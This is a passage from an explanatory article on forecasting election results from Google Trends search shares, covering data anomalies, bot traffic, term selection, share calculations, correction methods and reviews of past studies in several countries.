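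In mid-October 2025, many unrelated search terms also jumped at the same time and in the same way, according to TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal*. The company, which sells search data to investors, blamed a change in how Google samples or scales its data. It did not prove this, but the explanation is plausible. Search interest is a share of all searches, so it can't rise for everything at once, and brands and new technologies have no obvious reason to become popular on the same day.

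A similar anomaly had appeared two years earlier. On November 6, 2023, Moon and Barlev saw that nearly every term they checked had spiked or collapsed worldwide on October 30. When they repeated the requests over the following days, the anomaly was gone. They recommend waiting to see whether such patterns disappear and not using the data if they don't, but a forecaster who sees one on the weekend before an election may not have time to wait.

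AI may also change how people phrase their questions. Someone who used to search for "Smith taxes" and then "Smith abortion" might now ask AI Mode about Smith's tax plan and follow up with "and what about abortion?", which doesn't contain the candidate's name. Google doesn't explain on its help page whether Trends counts questions typed into AI Mode, or whether it would connect the follow-up to Smith.

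When voters ask ChatGPT or another chatbot instead of Google, their questions don't appear in Google's data unless the chatbot searches Google for them. This changes search shares only if some candidates' supporters switch more than others. If candidates A and B have equal search shares and 20% of the searches by A's supporters move to chatbots, compared with 5% for B's, A's share drops from 50% to 45.7%. The growth in Google's total searches doesn't rule out such a shift, because people could be asking Google more questions overall but fewer about politics.

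### Automated searches and manipulation

Someone could also try to change search shares on purpose. If people make K real searches for all the candidates together, the number of fake searches needed to raise one candidate's share is:

fake searches = K × (target share − real share) / (1 − target share)

Raising a candidate's share of searches from 50% to 55% would take about 1,100 fake searches on a day with 10,000 real ones. In a small state with 400 real searches, it would take about 44. The fake searches would have to look as if they came from different people and get past Google's filters for automated activity.

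Google has publicly become more confident about those filters. In April 2026, it warned on its help page that Trends data can reflect automated searches and attempts to spam its search results. It added that removing these searches would alert spammers and make it harder to keep such searches out of other Google products where accurate search data are critical. By July, Google said it filters out "the vast majority of irregular activity" and that the rest appears only "in very rare cases", but it gave no figures in either version.

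Google Trends has shown large anomalies before. In 2019, Search Engine Roundtable reported that someone had seen daily searches for "loans" jump from seven or eight thousand to about four million. The spike also appeared in Google Trends, including in countries like Germany, where people don't normally search for the English word. Google looked into it, but the person who reported the spike did not know whether automated searches or a fault in Google Search had caused it.

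Automated traffic is still getting into at least one other Google dataset. In *November Click Spikes In Google Search Console Are Bot Traffic*, published two days after the American midterm elections, Haynes (2026) blamed bots for a sudden rise in clicks in Search Console, the tool that shows website owners how people find their pages. Search Console and Trends are separate products, so this doesn't show that the same traffic affected searches for candidates.

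The 2019 case suggests checking whether a spike in searches also appears abroad. If searches for a candidate for governor of Ohio suddenly rise in Germany and Brazil too, and the candidate hasn't been in the international news, the spike probably doesn't come from voters. A more careful campaign could evade this check by using only internet connections in Ohio.

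## Turning the index into a forecast of vote shares

A forecaster first decides which search terms to enter in Google Trends. Germans interested in the Social Democrats can search for the party's abbreviation (SPD), its full name (Sozialdemokratische Partei Deutschlands) or its leading candidate. Hardly anyone types the full name, so the choice is between the abbreviation and the candidate.

Before Britain's 2010 election, people searched more for the parties than for their leaders, but Yasseri and Bright found the leaders' names more reliable. The most popular search term is therefore not always the best one, although Hölzl and colleagues report that popularity is the most common specific reason researchers give for choosing a term.

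A forecaster can also combine the party's name with the candidate's. Researchers who studied the German elections of 2009 to 2021 joined the two with a plus sign, as in "SPD + Olaf Scholz". Google should count a search for "Olaf Scholz SPD" only once in such a group, whereas requesting the two terms separately and adding the values would count it twice.

The plus sign is worth checking, because it apparently didn't work when Hölzl and colleagues submitted their review. One test is to put "SPD", "Olaf Scholz" and "SPD + Olaf Scholz" in the same request. The combined index should never be lower than either of the others, apart from small random differences.

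The wording and spelling of a query also affect which searches it counts. "Angela Merkel" counts only searches that contain both words, so it misses everyone who typed just "Merkel". The German researchers' queries for 2013 and 2017 included "Sarah Wagenknecht", but the Left party politician spells her first name Sahra, so the query would have missed people who spelled it correctly.

Some voters also use more than one script. In *Social Media Would Not Lie*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2018) entered the names of the three candidates in Taiwan's 2016 presidential election in both traditional and simplified Chinese characters.

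### Party names that are ordinary words

Two German party names are ambiguous as search terms. "Grüne" is also a color, and "Linke" also means "left", so a search for pain in the left shoulder ("Schmerzen linke Schulter") counts toward the Left party.

The German researchers compared Google's main category filters and chose "Law & Government", which gave much better results than unfiltered data. However, a filter can distort search shares if it removes more of one party's genuine searches than another's. Suppose two parties get equally many searches, but one is led by a former television star, and Google classifies many searches for him as entertainment. If the filter keeps 60% of the searches for his party and 90% of those for the other, their search shares will be 40% and 60%.

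German word endings can also distort the comparison between parties. The Greens usually call themselves "Die Grünen", but under Google's rules "Grüne" doesn't match "Grünen", so a forecaster needs "Grüne + Grünen" to count both. "Linke" does match "Die Linke", the Left party's usual name. Using only "Grüne" and "Linke" could therefore undercount searches for the Greens much more than searches for the Left.

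Topics would avoid most of these spelling problems, and the Google News Initiative describes them as generally more reliable than typed words. Hölzl and colleagues strongly recommend typed words instead, because a topic's contents are secret and may have changed. Typed words are probably better for testing a method on several past elections, since a change in a topic's contents could look like a change in support. A topic may be better for a single election in which many people misspell a candidate's name. If topics and typed words give very different shares, the forecaster should be less confident in both.

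Google's new Explore page can suggest up to eight search terms using Gemini, its AI model, but Google warns that this feature is experimental and may be inaccurate. Anyone who uses it should check that no party is missing.

### Choosing terms because they fit past results

Hölzl and colleagues warn that trying every possible search term on a past election and keeping those that come closest to the result is likely to lead to cherry-picking and spurious correlations.

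Suppose a forecaster tries 20 sets of terms, and each has a 10% chance of coming within two points of the result by luck. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one set succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance that at least one set succeeds in both of two elections is 18%, and in all of three elections it is 2%. Real sets of terms overlap, so these chances would be somewhat lower, but a good fit with one election is still weak evidence that a set of terms can forecast vote shares.

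The German researchers had reasons for the search terms they chose, but they also kept the leading candidates in their queries because this improved the predictions for the elections they were studying. In 2013 the Left had eight leading candidates, and the researchers picked the two who seemed relevant. A forecaster working before the vote would have had to make such choices without knowing which ones would improve the forecast.

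It is safer to choose terms using earlier elections and test them on a later one, or to publish them before the vote. A forecaster can also check the related searches that Google Trends lists for each term. If many of those listed for "Linke" are about left shoulders and arms, the term needs a filter, whatever the last election result was.

Many researchers don't explain or test their search terms. In the review by Hölzl and colleagues, 58% of the studies gave a reason for their choice of terms, and 35% checked whether the terms measured what they were supposed to. Among studies of behavior, such as voting, 68% gave a reason and about half did a check.

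### Calculating the share

For a referendum, forecasters can use the "no" share, as Raubenheimer's team did in New Zealand. *Can Google Trends predict referendum elections* (2016), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, gives two reasons to prefer this measure. It is always between 0 and 1, and it can be compared directly with a vote share.

When the data cover several days, there are two ways to calculate the share. The window method averages each candidate's index over the whole data window and then divides:

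share = candidate's average index / sum of all candidates' average indexes

The daily method calculates a share for each day and then averages the shares:

share = average over all days of (candidate's index / sum of all candidates' indexes that day)

The two methods give slightly different results for the example in the first section, where B had 250 of 750 candidate searches on Monday and 400 of 1,600 on Tuesday. The index values here are unrounded.

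| | Weight of Monday | Weight of Tuesday | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search counts | 31.9% | 68.1% | 27.7% |
| Window method | 48.4% | 51.6% | 29.0% |
| Daily method | 50.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |

B did better on Monday than on Tuesday, so its share is higher when Monday has more weight. The daily method weights every day equally, while the window method gives more weight to days when the candidates' combined share of all Google searches is higher. That combined share was only slightly higher on Tuesday (0.080%) than on Monday (0.075%).

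The choice matters more when one day is unusual. Suppose A and B each have an index of 10 on six days of a week, but A has 100 and B has 20 on the seventh, the day of a debate. The window method gives A 160 / 240, or 66.7%. The daily method gives A 50% on six days and 83.3% on the day of the debate, for an average of 54.8%. If A's supporters were searching more because of the debate, the window method greatly overstates A's support.

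But the daily method has a larger sampling error, because it gives days with few searches as much weight as busy days. If Google's sample contains 100 searches for the two candidates on each ordinary day and 600 on the day of the debate, the standard error is about 1.8 points with the daily method and 1.4 with the window method. In most campaigns, protection against spikes is worth the extra error. In a small state with only a handful of searches a day, the window method may be better.

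Xie and colleagues used the daily method and averaged the shares over 30 days. Erokhin used it for the last seven days before each election and found that the shares were more closely related to election results than the candidates' average index values were. This doesn't show that the daily method is better than the window method, because he didn't divide those averages by their sum, as the window method requires.

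### Days with an index of 0

The daily method breaks down on a day when every candidate has an index of 0, because the forecaster would have to divide by zero. Erokhin therefore replaced every 0 with 1 before calculating the shares. He illustrates this with two parties:

| | Party A | Party B | A's share after replacing 0 with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60 | 80 | 42.9% |
| Day 2 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
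| Day 3 | 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Average | 20 | 60 | 31.3% |

B's share is the remaining 68.7%. With the window method, A would get 20 / 80, or 25%.

Day 2 has no usable data, but the replacement treats it as a tie. Without that day, A's average would be 21.9%, so the invented tie raises it by more than 9 points. With five parties, a day without usable data gives each party 20%. A party with 2% of the searches on the other six days of the week would then average 4.6%.

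Replacing 0 with 1 also distorts the shares on days when only some parties have a 0. If the leading party has an index of 3 and four others have 0, the leader gets 3/7, or 43%, and each of the others gets 14%. Values this low are common on ordinary days if a debate or scandal has set the peak. When a 0 comes from rounding, the true value is below 0.5, so the replacement more than doubles it.

Erokhin acknowledges that this can overstate a party's share, but he wanted to keep every contender in the calculation. A forecaster could also keep every contender by leaving out only the days when all values are 0. The window method doesn't need replacement values either, as long as at least one candidate has a positive index at some point. It will still understate a minor party with many zeros, and a separate request with a suitable anchor term is better for such a party than any replacement value.

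Hölzl and colleagues describe another workaround, which Stephens-Davidowitz proposed. The forecaster requests a common word, such as "weather", and the same word joined to the candidate's name with a plus sign. Subtracting the first series from the second gives an estimate for the candidate, even if the name alone is too rare for Google to report.

The common word must not be too common, though. Suppose the sample contains about 400 searches for the word and 20 for the candidate. If Google draws separate samples for the word alone and for the two terms combined, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of √(400 + 420), or about 29 searches, which is more than the candidate's total.

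### Parties that the forecaster leaves out

Search shares add up to 100% for the parties in the comparison, but those parties rarely win 100% of the vote. Suppose five parties win 30%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 7%, and smaller parties share the remaining 8%. Even if people searched in the same proportions as they voted, a forecaster who left out the smaller parties would get 32.6%, 27.2%, 21.7%, 10.9% and 7.6%. Every forecast is too high, and the mean absolute error is 1.6 points.

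The correction is simple:

forecast = search share × (1 − expected vote share of the omitted parties)

German polls have put the smaller parties at up to 8.7% in total. With 8.7% set aside for them, a party with a search share of 25% would get a forecast of 22.8%. The smaller parties' expected share has to come from a poll or a previous result, because the search data don't include them.

A forecaster could instead add a search term for each small party, but that may cause larger errors, since searches tend to overstate support for small parties. Erokhin recalls a 2010 paper by Tumasjan and colleagues that used Twitter data to predict Germany's 2009 election. Critics faulted it for leaving out smaller parties. The Pirate Party, which the paper left out, was the most mentioned party on Twitter but won only 2% of the vote. Omitting it made Twitter look like a much better predictor than it was.

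Forecasters should choose which parties to include by a rule they can apply before the vote, such as including every party above 3% in the polls. Including only parties already in parliament would have excluded the new Alternative for Germany (AfD) in 2013, which won 4.7% of the vote. Yasseri and Bright found that search data responded quickly to the AfD's rise, so excluding the party would have lost one of the advantages of using search data.

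### Choosing the data window

A short data window reflects recent opinion but is sensitive to single events. Suppose a candidate has 40% of the searches every day, except for one day when a television appearance raises the share to 70%. If the window includes that day, the daily method gives the candidate 44.3% with a 7-day window, 41.1% with a 28-day window, and 40.3% with a 91-day window.

A long window includes old opinion. If w is the width of the window and d is its distance, the average day in it is this many days before the vote:

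average age = d + (w − 1) / 2

If the window ends the day before the vote, the data in a 7-day window are on average 4 days old on election day, and those in a 91-day window are 46 days old. If support for a candidate is rising by 0.1 points a day and search shares follow it exactly, the 7-day average will be 0.4 points too low and the 91-day average 4.6 points too low.

A long window is better when support is stable and searches are erratic, and a short one is better when support is changing. The forecaster can't tell which is happening from search data alone. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the share over several window lengths and compare them. If the 7-day share is far above the 28-day share, the forecaster should look for an event that might explain it.

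Polykalas, Prezerakos and Konidaris (2013), in *An algorithm based on Google Trends´ data for future prediction*, recommend filtering out the effects of social events that coincide with the campaign. But a forecaster who decides case by case which spikes are noise can easily remove those that don't fit the expected result. Using the median of the daily shares instead of the mean avoids such decisions. In the example with the television appearance, the median is 40% for all three widths. With more than two candidates, the medians may not add up to 100%, in which case the forecaster has to rescale them.

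The time between the searches and the vote matters because people may not be thinking about the election yet when they search. Xie and colleagues combined Google searches with data from Facebook, Twitter and campaign websites, using a Kalman filter to adjust the weight of each source every day. Searches had little weight at first, but about a month before the vote they became the second most useful source, after Facebook likes. The researchers suggest that early searches for the candidates were rather random because the election wasn't yet a major subject. If so, a window that ends three months before the vote would contain many searches that have little to do with voting.

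Most researchers use a window of one or two weeks, or one or three months, that ends the day before the election, and they rarely explain why. The German researchers tested eight widths, from 7 to 91 days, at 150 distances from the election, which makes 1,200 windows for each election. Comparing so many windows shows how much the choice matters. But picking the best of the 1,200 after the election creates a worse version of the problem with picking the best search terms.

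### Correcting with the previous election

If searches overstated a party's support at the last election, they may do so again. Polykalas, Prezerakos and Konidaris (2013), in *A General Purpose Model for Future Prediction Based on Web Search Data*, studied six elections in Greece and Spain, and used previous results to correct for this:

forecast = current search share × (previous vote share / previous search share)

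Here is a made-up example with three parties:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous vote share | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Previous search share | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Correction factor | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Current search share | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Corrected share | 36.0% | 35.0% | 31.3% |
| Rescaled to 100% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 30.6% |

The uncorrected searches put A 15 points ahead of B. After the correction, A leads by only one point.

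Correcting search shares with a factor from the previous election assumes that each party's ratio of votes to searches stays the same between elections, usually for four or five years. A new leader can change that ratio. In Germany, the Christian Democrats' factor for 2021 came from searches in 2017, when Angela Merkel led the party, but its candidate in 2021 was Armin Laschet. Google's users and data may also have changed. A new party has no previous result, so the German researchers left the AfD's search share uncorrected in 2013.

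The ratio can change even if everyone keeps the same search habits. In the model from the second section, A had 40% of the vote and 50.7% of the searches, because B's voters were curious about A. If A's support rises to 45%, its search share becomes 53.1%. The correction then gives A 42.3% after rescaling, a gain of 2.3 points instead of 5. Because people also search for parties they don't vote for, search shares rise and fall less than vote shares, and multiplying by a constant doesn't correct this. This may help explain why Yasseri and Bright found search data least effective at predicting the decline of a previously popular party.

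The correction factor is uncertain for small parties. If a party won 3% of the vote with a measured 0.5% of the searches, its factor is 6. If its true search share was 1%, the factor should have been 3, and the forecast will be twice as high as it should be. For every party, the forecaster should calculate the past and current search shares over time windows of the same width and distance from the election, using the same type of search terms.

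### Correcting with a recent poll

A forecaster can also use a poll in place of the previous result:

forecast = search share since the poll × (poll share / search share in the period before the poll)

Suppose a poll puts A at 30% and B at 70%. A had 40% of the searches in the two weeks before the poll and has had 44% since. A's corrected share is 44% × 30/40, or 33%, and B's is 56% × 70/60, or 65.3%. After rescaling the shares to sum to 100%, the forecast is 33.6% for A and 66.4% for B.

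This correction requires only that the ratio of support to searches stay the same for a few weeks, which is more plausible than it staying the same for four years. But a burst of publicity can change the ratio even within weeks. Suppose A appeared on a popular television show just before the poll, which raised A's search share from 40% to 50%, and the share has since returned to 40%. A's support is still 30%, but the forecast falls to 22.2%, because the correction converts the drop in searches into a loss of voters.

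The search share before the poll should cover the days up to the interviews, not up to publication, because pollsters often publish their results several days after they interview people. If the data window contains several polls, the forecaster can divide the window at each poll, correct each part with the poll at its start, and average the results. The German researchers did this with polls that came out about every two weeks.

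This method brings the poll's information into the forecast. Rearranging the formula makes this clear:

forecast = poll share × (search share since the poll / search share before the poll)

If search shares don't change, the forecast is the poll. A forecast may therefore be accurate only because the poll was, so the right baseline is the same poll without any search data. The correction with the previous election likewise multiplies that election's result by the change in search share, so its baseline should be the previous result.

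## How closely search shares have matched election results

In 2011, Lui, Metaxas and Mustafaraj of Wellesley College published one of the first large tests of search data as an election forecast. They looked at races for the US Congress in 2008 and 2010 and checked how often Google Trends pointed to the winner. In some races Google had data for only one candidate, presumably because too few people had searched for the other, and the researchers analyzed those races separately. The Journalist's Resource's *Predicting U.S. elections through search volume in Google Trends* lists their success rates:

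| | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for one candidate, all races | 70% | 52% |
| Data for one candidate, highly contested races | 81% | 39% |
| Data for both candidates, all races | 43% | 40% |
| Data for both candidates, highly contested races | 33% | 39% |

The researchers compared their results with incumbency, New York Times polls and chance, and concluded that Google Trends was not a good predictor in either year. Guessing at random would have been right about half the time, and House incumbents win roughly nine races in ten in most years.

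The drop from 81% to 39% shows the risk of relying on small tests. A study of only the highly contested 2008 races with data for one candidate could have made the method look promising, but two years later it would have done worse than chance.

Searches may predict results better for some candidates than for others. Salem and Stephany (2020) studied 1,755 candidates for Congress in 2016 and 2018, using views of their Wikipedia pages instead of Google searches. Incumbents' pages tended to get more visitors, but page views were a better predictor for challengers, especially well-funded ones with little television coverage. If Google searches work the same way, comparing two candidates' totals gives equal weight to searches for a familiar senator and searches for an unknown rival, although searches for the rival are probably a better predictor of votes.

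In a student project on the 2022 Senate elections, Lundrigan found that people in Georgia searched for Herschel Walker almost three times as often as for the incumbent, Raphael Warnock, which gives Walker a search share of nearly 75%. Walker, a former football star whom nearly everyone in the state already knew, got slightly less than half of the two-party vote in November and lost the runoff in December.

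### American states in 2012

A method can also use searches to adjust an older election result. Granka (2013), who worked at Google, tried this in *Using Online Search Traffic to Predict US Presidential Elections*. She fitted a model to the state results of 2004 and 2008, then estimated the Republican vote share in each state in 2012. Her baseline used only the state's previous result, and the full model added searches from July of the election year.

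| | Previous result only | With searches and other data |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 3.41 points | 2.90 points |
| States with the wrong winner | 4 | 2 |
| Average prediction interval | ±9.9 points | ±6.2 points |

The prediction interval is the range in which the result is likely to fall, according to the model. Another version of the model, which estimated the ratio of Republican to Democratic votes, got only Indiana wrong.

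Part of the improvement comes from variables other than candidate searches. The full model also includes the percentage of residents with a college degree, the percentage of households with a computer, and searches for "taxes". A fairer baseline would have included the education and computer figures too. Granka also tested the ratio of Republican to Democratic searches within each state, the closest measure in her study to a search share, but left it out because it wasn't significant alongside the other variables. The candidate search variables that remained compare search interest in each candidate in a state with that candidate's national average.

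Her baseline was also easy to beat. According to her state-by-state figures, it underestimated the Republican, Mitt Romney, in every state except Alaska. On average it was about 3.3 points too low. Adding that amount in every state would have cut the average error to about 1.9 points, compared with 2.90 for the model with searches. Forecasters could not have known the exact correction in advance, but they could have made most of it using national polls, which showed a much closer race than in 2008.

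Granka used data available by July 31, 2012, more than three months before the vote, but published the results in April 2013. She wrote that the true test would be the next presidential election.

### Winners, rankings and vote shares

Yasseri and Bright's comparison of three countries shows that whether searches matched an election result can depend on how a match is defined. In Iran's 2013 presidential election, people searched far more for Hassan Rouhani than for his rivals, and he won in the first round with 50.9% of the vote. His highest poll result had been only 42%. But the candidate with the second-most searches did not finish second.

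In Germany the same year, Yasseri and Bright found that searches on election day put the two largest parties in the right order and roughly the right distance apart, but greatly overstated support for the Free Democrats. In Britain in 2010, searches for party names overstated support for the Liberal Democrats. Searches for the party leaders put all four in the right order, but showed David Cameron barely ahead of Gordon Brown, although Cameron's party beat Brown's by 7 points.

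Search shares correctly indicated the winner in all three countries if leaders' names are used as the search terms in Britain, but in at least two of the countries the same data did not closely match the vote shares of all the parties.

### Referendums

Referendums avoid some of these difficulties because they have only two options and no famous candidates. Two researchers applied the same simple share to six European referendums between 2014 and 2017, mostly comparing searches for the local words for "yes" and "no". For the British vote on EU membership, they used "remain" and "leave". The table shows their figures for roughly the last week before each vote.

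| Referendum | Option | Search share | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2014 | No | 55.9% | 55.3% | 0.6 points |
| Greece, 2015 | No | 56.0% | 61.3% | 5.3 points |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | Leave | 55.0% | 51.9% | 3.1 points |
| Hungary, 2016 | No | 95.9% | 98.4% | 2.5 points |
| Italy, 2016 | No | 50.4% | 59.1% | 8.7 points |

The winning side had the larger search share in all five votes in the table, and the mean absolute error is about 4 points. In Greece, the search share was closer to the result than the three polls the researchers cite, which put "no" at 49% to 54.5%. However, a forecaster who always predicted "no" would also have picked the winner in all four yes-or-no votes.

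The sixth referendum, in Turkey in 2017, is missing because the researchers didn't produce a national forecast. Searches for "hayır" (no) were at times extremely rare in Turkey, though 48.8% of voters chose it. The researchers instead reported results for Turkish voters in Germany, France and the Netherlands.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the period the search data covers. In the month before each referendum, "no" had 64.5% of the searches in Scotland and "leave" had 60.7% in Britain, each about 9 points too high. The reported figure for "leave" on the final day was 51.8%, almost exactly the result. In Italy, the best figure came from a month of data. Each of these periods is reasonable, but a forecaster has to choose one before knowing which will come closest.

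Nikos Askitas tracked searches for the same two words in real time before the British vote and saw the opposite. A day before the vote, The Monkey Cage's *What do Google search results tell us about the Brexit vote* (2016) quoted his reading that "the remain side is still ahead", though he added that "leave" was catching up quickly. In the later study, "leave" was ahead for almost the whole month, except on the day after the murder of Jo Cox, a member of parliament who supported remaining.

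The two analyses may differ because "remain" and "leave" are everyday words that also appear in irrelevant searches. Askitas wrote that he might still be able to remove those searches, while the later study filtered them using Google's category for campaigns and elections. If the choice of filter can change which side leads, readers need to know when the researcher chose it.

Askitas had done better the year before. *Calling the Greek Referendum on the Nose with Google Trends* (2015) describes his forecast of 60% for "no", which he tweeted one minute before voting ended. The result was 61.3%. The tweet is good evidence that he didn't adjust the number afterward. After Ireland's referendum on same-sex marriage in May 2015, he showed how comparing hourly searches for "vote yes" and "vote no" from the week before the vote could have predicted the 62% for "yes".

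### Who won in 2016?

The simplest forecasting rule is that the candidate with the most searches will win. In *Google Trends as a Predictor of Presidential Elections*, Prado-Román, Gómez-Martínez and Orden-Cruz (2021) tested this rule on the four American elections up to 2016 and the last five Canadian ones. They report that it predicted the winner every time. They named the American election of November 2020 as the next one to watch.

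In 2016, Donald Trump had the most searches and won the presidency, but Hillary Clinton won more votes. For 2020, Glauser, Savoy and Schmid, in *Monitoring of the Last US Presidential Elections*, used data from numerous search engines and found more searches for Trump than for Joe Biden, who won both the presidency and the popular vote.

| Election | Most searches | Most votes | President |
|---|---|---|---|
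| 2004 | Bush | Bush | Bush |
| 2008 | Obama | Obama | Obama |
| 2012 | Obama | Obama | Obama |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2020 | Trump | Biden | Biden |

The candidate with the most searches became president in four of these five elections and won the popular vote in three. The winner of the popular vote led the final national polling averages in all five.

A national search share is most naturally compared with the popular vote, since both are national measures. In 2016, Trump's national search share was about 18 points above his share of the two-party vote. He won the election through narrow victories in a few states, which a national total can't identify. State-level searches should do better if they really measure support, but Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz found before the vote that they pointed to Trump in every state, and he won 30 of the 50. The search data did favor the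 eventual winner, but counting 2016 as a success for that reason means ignoring nearly everything else the data implied.

Canada has the same problem. Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the most seats in 2019, but the Conservatives got more votes.

In Kirby, in *Google predicted Donald Trump would win the election*, the Canadian magazine Maclean's applied searches to seats directly. Jason Kirby had used one day of searches for the party leaders to estimate the seats in Canada's 2015 election:

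| | Estimated seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 189 | 184 |
| Conservatives | 108 | 99 |
| New Democrats | 34 | 44 |
| Greens | 7 | 1 |
| Bloc Québécois | 0 | 10 |

Kirby's seat forecast was impressive because polls had suggested that the Liberals would fall short of a majority. But if he simply divided the seats in proportion to searches, Trudeau had about 56% of the searches, while his party won only 39.5% of the vote. Canada's electoral system gives the leading party a larger share of seats than of votes, and searches happened to exaggerate Trudeau's lead by about as much. The same data would have predicted the vote poorly.

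Kirby then converted 90 days of American searches into electoral votes in the same way and got a Trump victory. He had downloaded the data before the polls closed. But most American states give all their electoral votes to one candidate, so there is no reason to expect a national search share to match the split of electoral votes.

### Four German elections

The most detailed comparison with polls covers the German elections of 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. The researchers estimated the main parties' vote shares from search shares alone, from search shares weighted by the previous election, and from search shares weighted by recent polls. They used 1,200 data windows (eight widths at 150 distances) for each election and method, which produced 14,400 forecasts, or "models" as they call them. Each forecast was averaged over ten samples of Google's data.

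Their baseline was the last poll in each window by Infratest dimap, a respected German pollster. This makes the comparison fair, because a search forecast made three months before the election is compared with a poll from about the same time. For 2021, they compared the mean absolute errors in 600 windows, using four of the eight window widths.

| Forecast for 2021 | Windows in which it beat the poll |
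|---|---|
| Search shares alone | 35 of 600 (6%) |
| Weighted by the previous election | 2 of 600 (0.3%) |
| Weighted by polls | 147 of 600 (24.5%) |

The forecasts weighted by polls did best, but they were still less accurate than the latest poll about three-quarters of the time. This may be partly because they also use older polls when the window is wide enough to contain several. Even so, a forecaster in 2021 would usually have been more accurate using the latest poll and ignoring the searches.

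Earlier elections look very different. With 91-day windows, search shares alone beat the polls this often:

| Election | Windows in which search shares alone beat the poll |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 0% |
| 2013 | 66% |
| 2017 | 97% |
| 2021 | 0% |

In Germany's 2021 election, search shares were less accurate than polls in every 91-day window, although the 2017 results could be read as showing that searches had become the more accurate measure.

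These percentages depend on the polls as much as on the searches. If search shares are off by 4 points in two elections, and the polls are off by 3 points in the first and 5 in the second, searches are less accurate than the polls in every comparison for the first election and more accurate in every comparison for the second, even though their own error is the same. The researchers note that the polls in their data were particularly inaccurate in 2017. They also speculate that Google's users may have been more representative of voters in 2013 and 2017, or that people may search differently in a heated campaign like that of 2021.

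The errors also differed between parties. In 2021, search shares usually underestimated the Social Democrats, who won, and overestimated the AfD. Seven-day windows gave erratic results, so the researchers recommend wider ones. Forecasts for 2021 became more accurate closer to the vote. With 14-day windows, the average error fell by about 2 points over 100 days. The researchers did not find this pattern in the other three elections.

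### Why 14,400 forecasts are still only four elections

A result of 97% is weaker evidence than passing nearly 150 separate tests would be, because the windows overlap. Two 91-day windows that end one day apart share 90 of their 91 days. All 150 windows of this width fit into 240 days, which is only long enough for two that don't overlap.

Even windows that share no days are not independent tests of the method, because they use the same parties, leaders and search terms, and the researchers compare them with the same election result. If a pollster overestimates one party throughout the year, the search forecast looks better by comparison in every window.

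Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as this many independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 150 windows and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is 150 / 135.1, or about 1.1. The 0.9 is made up, but any high correlation gives a result close to one. Adding more windows makes almost no difference. Taking more samples from Google doesn't help either, because it only measures the same searches more precisely.

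With wide windows, search shares alone therefore beat the polls in two elections and lost in two. If each election were an independent draw, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The many windows are still useful for showing how much a forecast changes when the forecaster picks different days.

The study was not a real forecast, as its authors acknowledge. They downloaded the data in December 2022, after all four elections, and kept search terms and a category filter that had worked well on those same elections. This should have made the search shares match the results more closely, so the poor matches in 2009 and 2021 are stronger evidence than the good ones in 2013 and 2017.

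### Forty-two elections in 2024

More elections are the obvious remedy, and Erokhin's study has 42 of them, from 32 countries. All took place in 2024 and needed only one round of voting. He calculated each contender's average daily search share over the week before the vote and compared it with the official result. For the 158 contenders, the best-fitting line was:

vote share = 3.3 + 0.767 × search share

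A contender with 10% of the searches would be expected to get about 11% of the vote, and one with 50% about 42%. The relationship is highly statistically significant, and search share accounts for 51.5% of the variation in vote share (R² = 0.515). Each additional percentage point of search share is associated with 7.3% higher odds of winning. Erokhin found no significant differences between world regions, but 42 elections are too few to rule them out.

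This is a clear association across many countries, but the line is not accurate enough for forecasting. The statistics Erokhin reports imply that its errors have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a party that the line puts at 30% could easily get 15% or 45%. Erokhin calls the study descriptive rather than predictive.

Part of the association also comes from the number of contenders rather than voters' preferences. If nobody else gets votes, the average search share and the average vote share are both 50% in an election with two contenders and 20% in an election with five. Mixing the two kinds of election creates a correlation even if searches don't help predict which contenders do better within each election.

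Suppose half of the elections have two contenders, with 60% and 40% of the vote, and the other half have five, with 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%. Each election's search shares are the same numbers in random order, so they are unrelated to who is ahead. A regression across all the contenders would still give, on average, a slope of about 0.66 and an R² of about 0.44, compared with Erokhin's 0.767 and 0.515.

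This means that zero is the wrong baseline for his R², but not that most of his result is an illusion, because his elections have a different mix of contenders. A forecaster who knew only the number of contenders in each election could divide 100% by that number and do much better than someone who gave every contender in every election the same share. A more informative test would subtract this equal share from both figures, or count how often the contender with the most searches won.

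The 158 contenders aren't independent data points. Within an election, a higher search share for one contender means a lower share for the others, and in a two-contender race the second share is 100% minus the first. Some countries also appear twice because they elected a president and a parliament, often on the same day. Erokhin's robust standard errors allow for errors of different sizes but not for this dependence, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than he reports.

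Keeping only the top five finishers also makes search shares look more accurate. If a celebrity candidate attracted 30% of the searches but finished sixth, the study would leave out a candidate whose search share overstated their support. The remaining candidates' search shares would also look more accurate, because they would be calculated to total 100% without the celebrity.

Some of the elections were easy to predict, including those in Russia, Rwanda and Azerbaijan, where longtime presidents officially won more than 85% of the vote. A large search share for such a president would match the result, but so would a prediction that he would stay in power. In Venezuela, the official count gave Nicolás Maduro a narrow majority, while the opposition published tally sheets showing a landslide for its candidate. If search shares disagree with a disputed count, the count may be wrong.

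Erokhin did not compare his figures with polls, so his study can't show whether search data would have added any information to a poll. He recommends that future work make this comparison and test the model on elections not used to build it.

### Published successes

Selective publication can make a useless method look good. Suppose many researchers each test a method on one election, and it picks the winner half the time by luck. If they publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, 80% of the published tests will be successes. A method that picks the winner 60% of the time would have a published success rate of 86%, so readers could hardly tell it from the useless one.

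Some researchers do report failures. Lui and her colleagues published a clearly negative result, and the German researchers included the elections in which searches did badly. Salem and Stephany describe earlier findings on Google searches and election outcomes as mostly weak. Even so, there is reason to be careful with any impressive result from a single download, because new samples often made significant results disappear in the repeated tests of economics papers described earlier.

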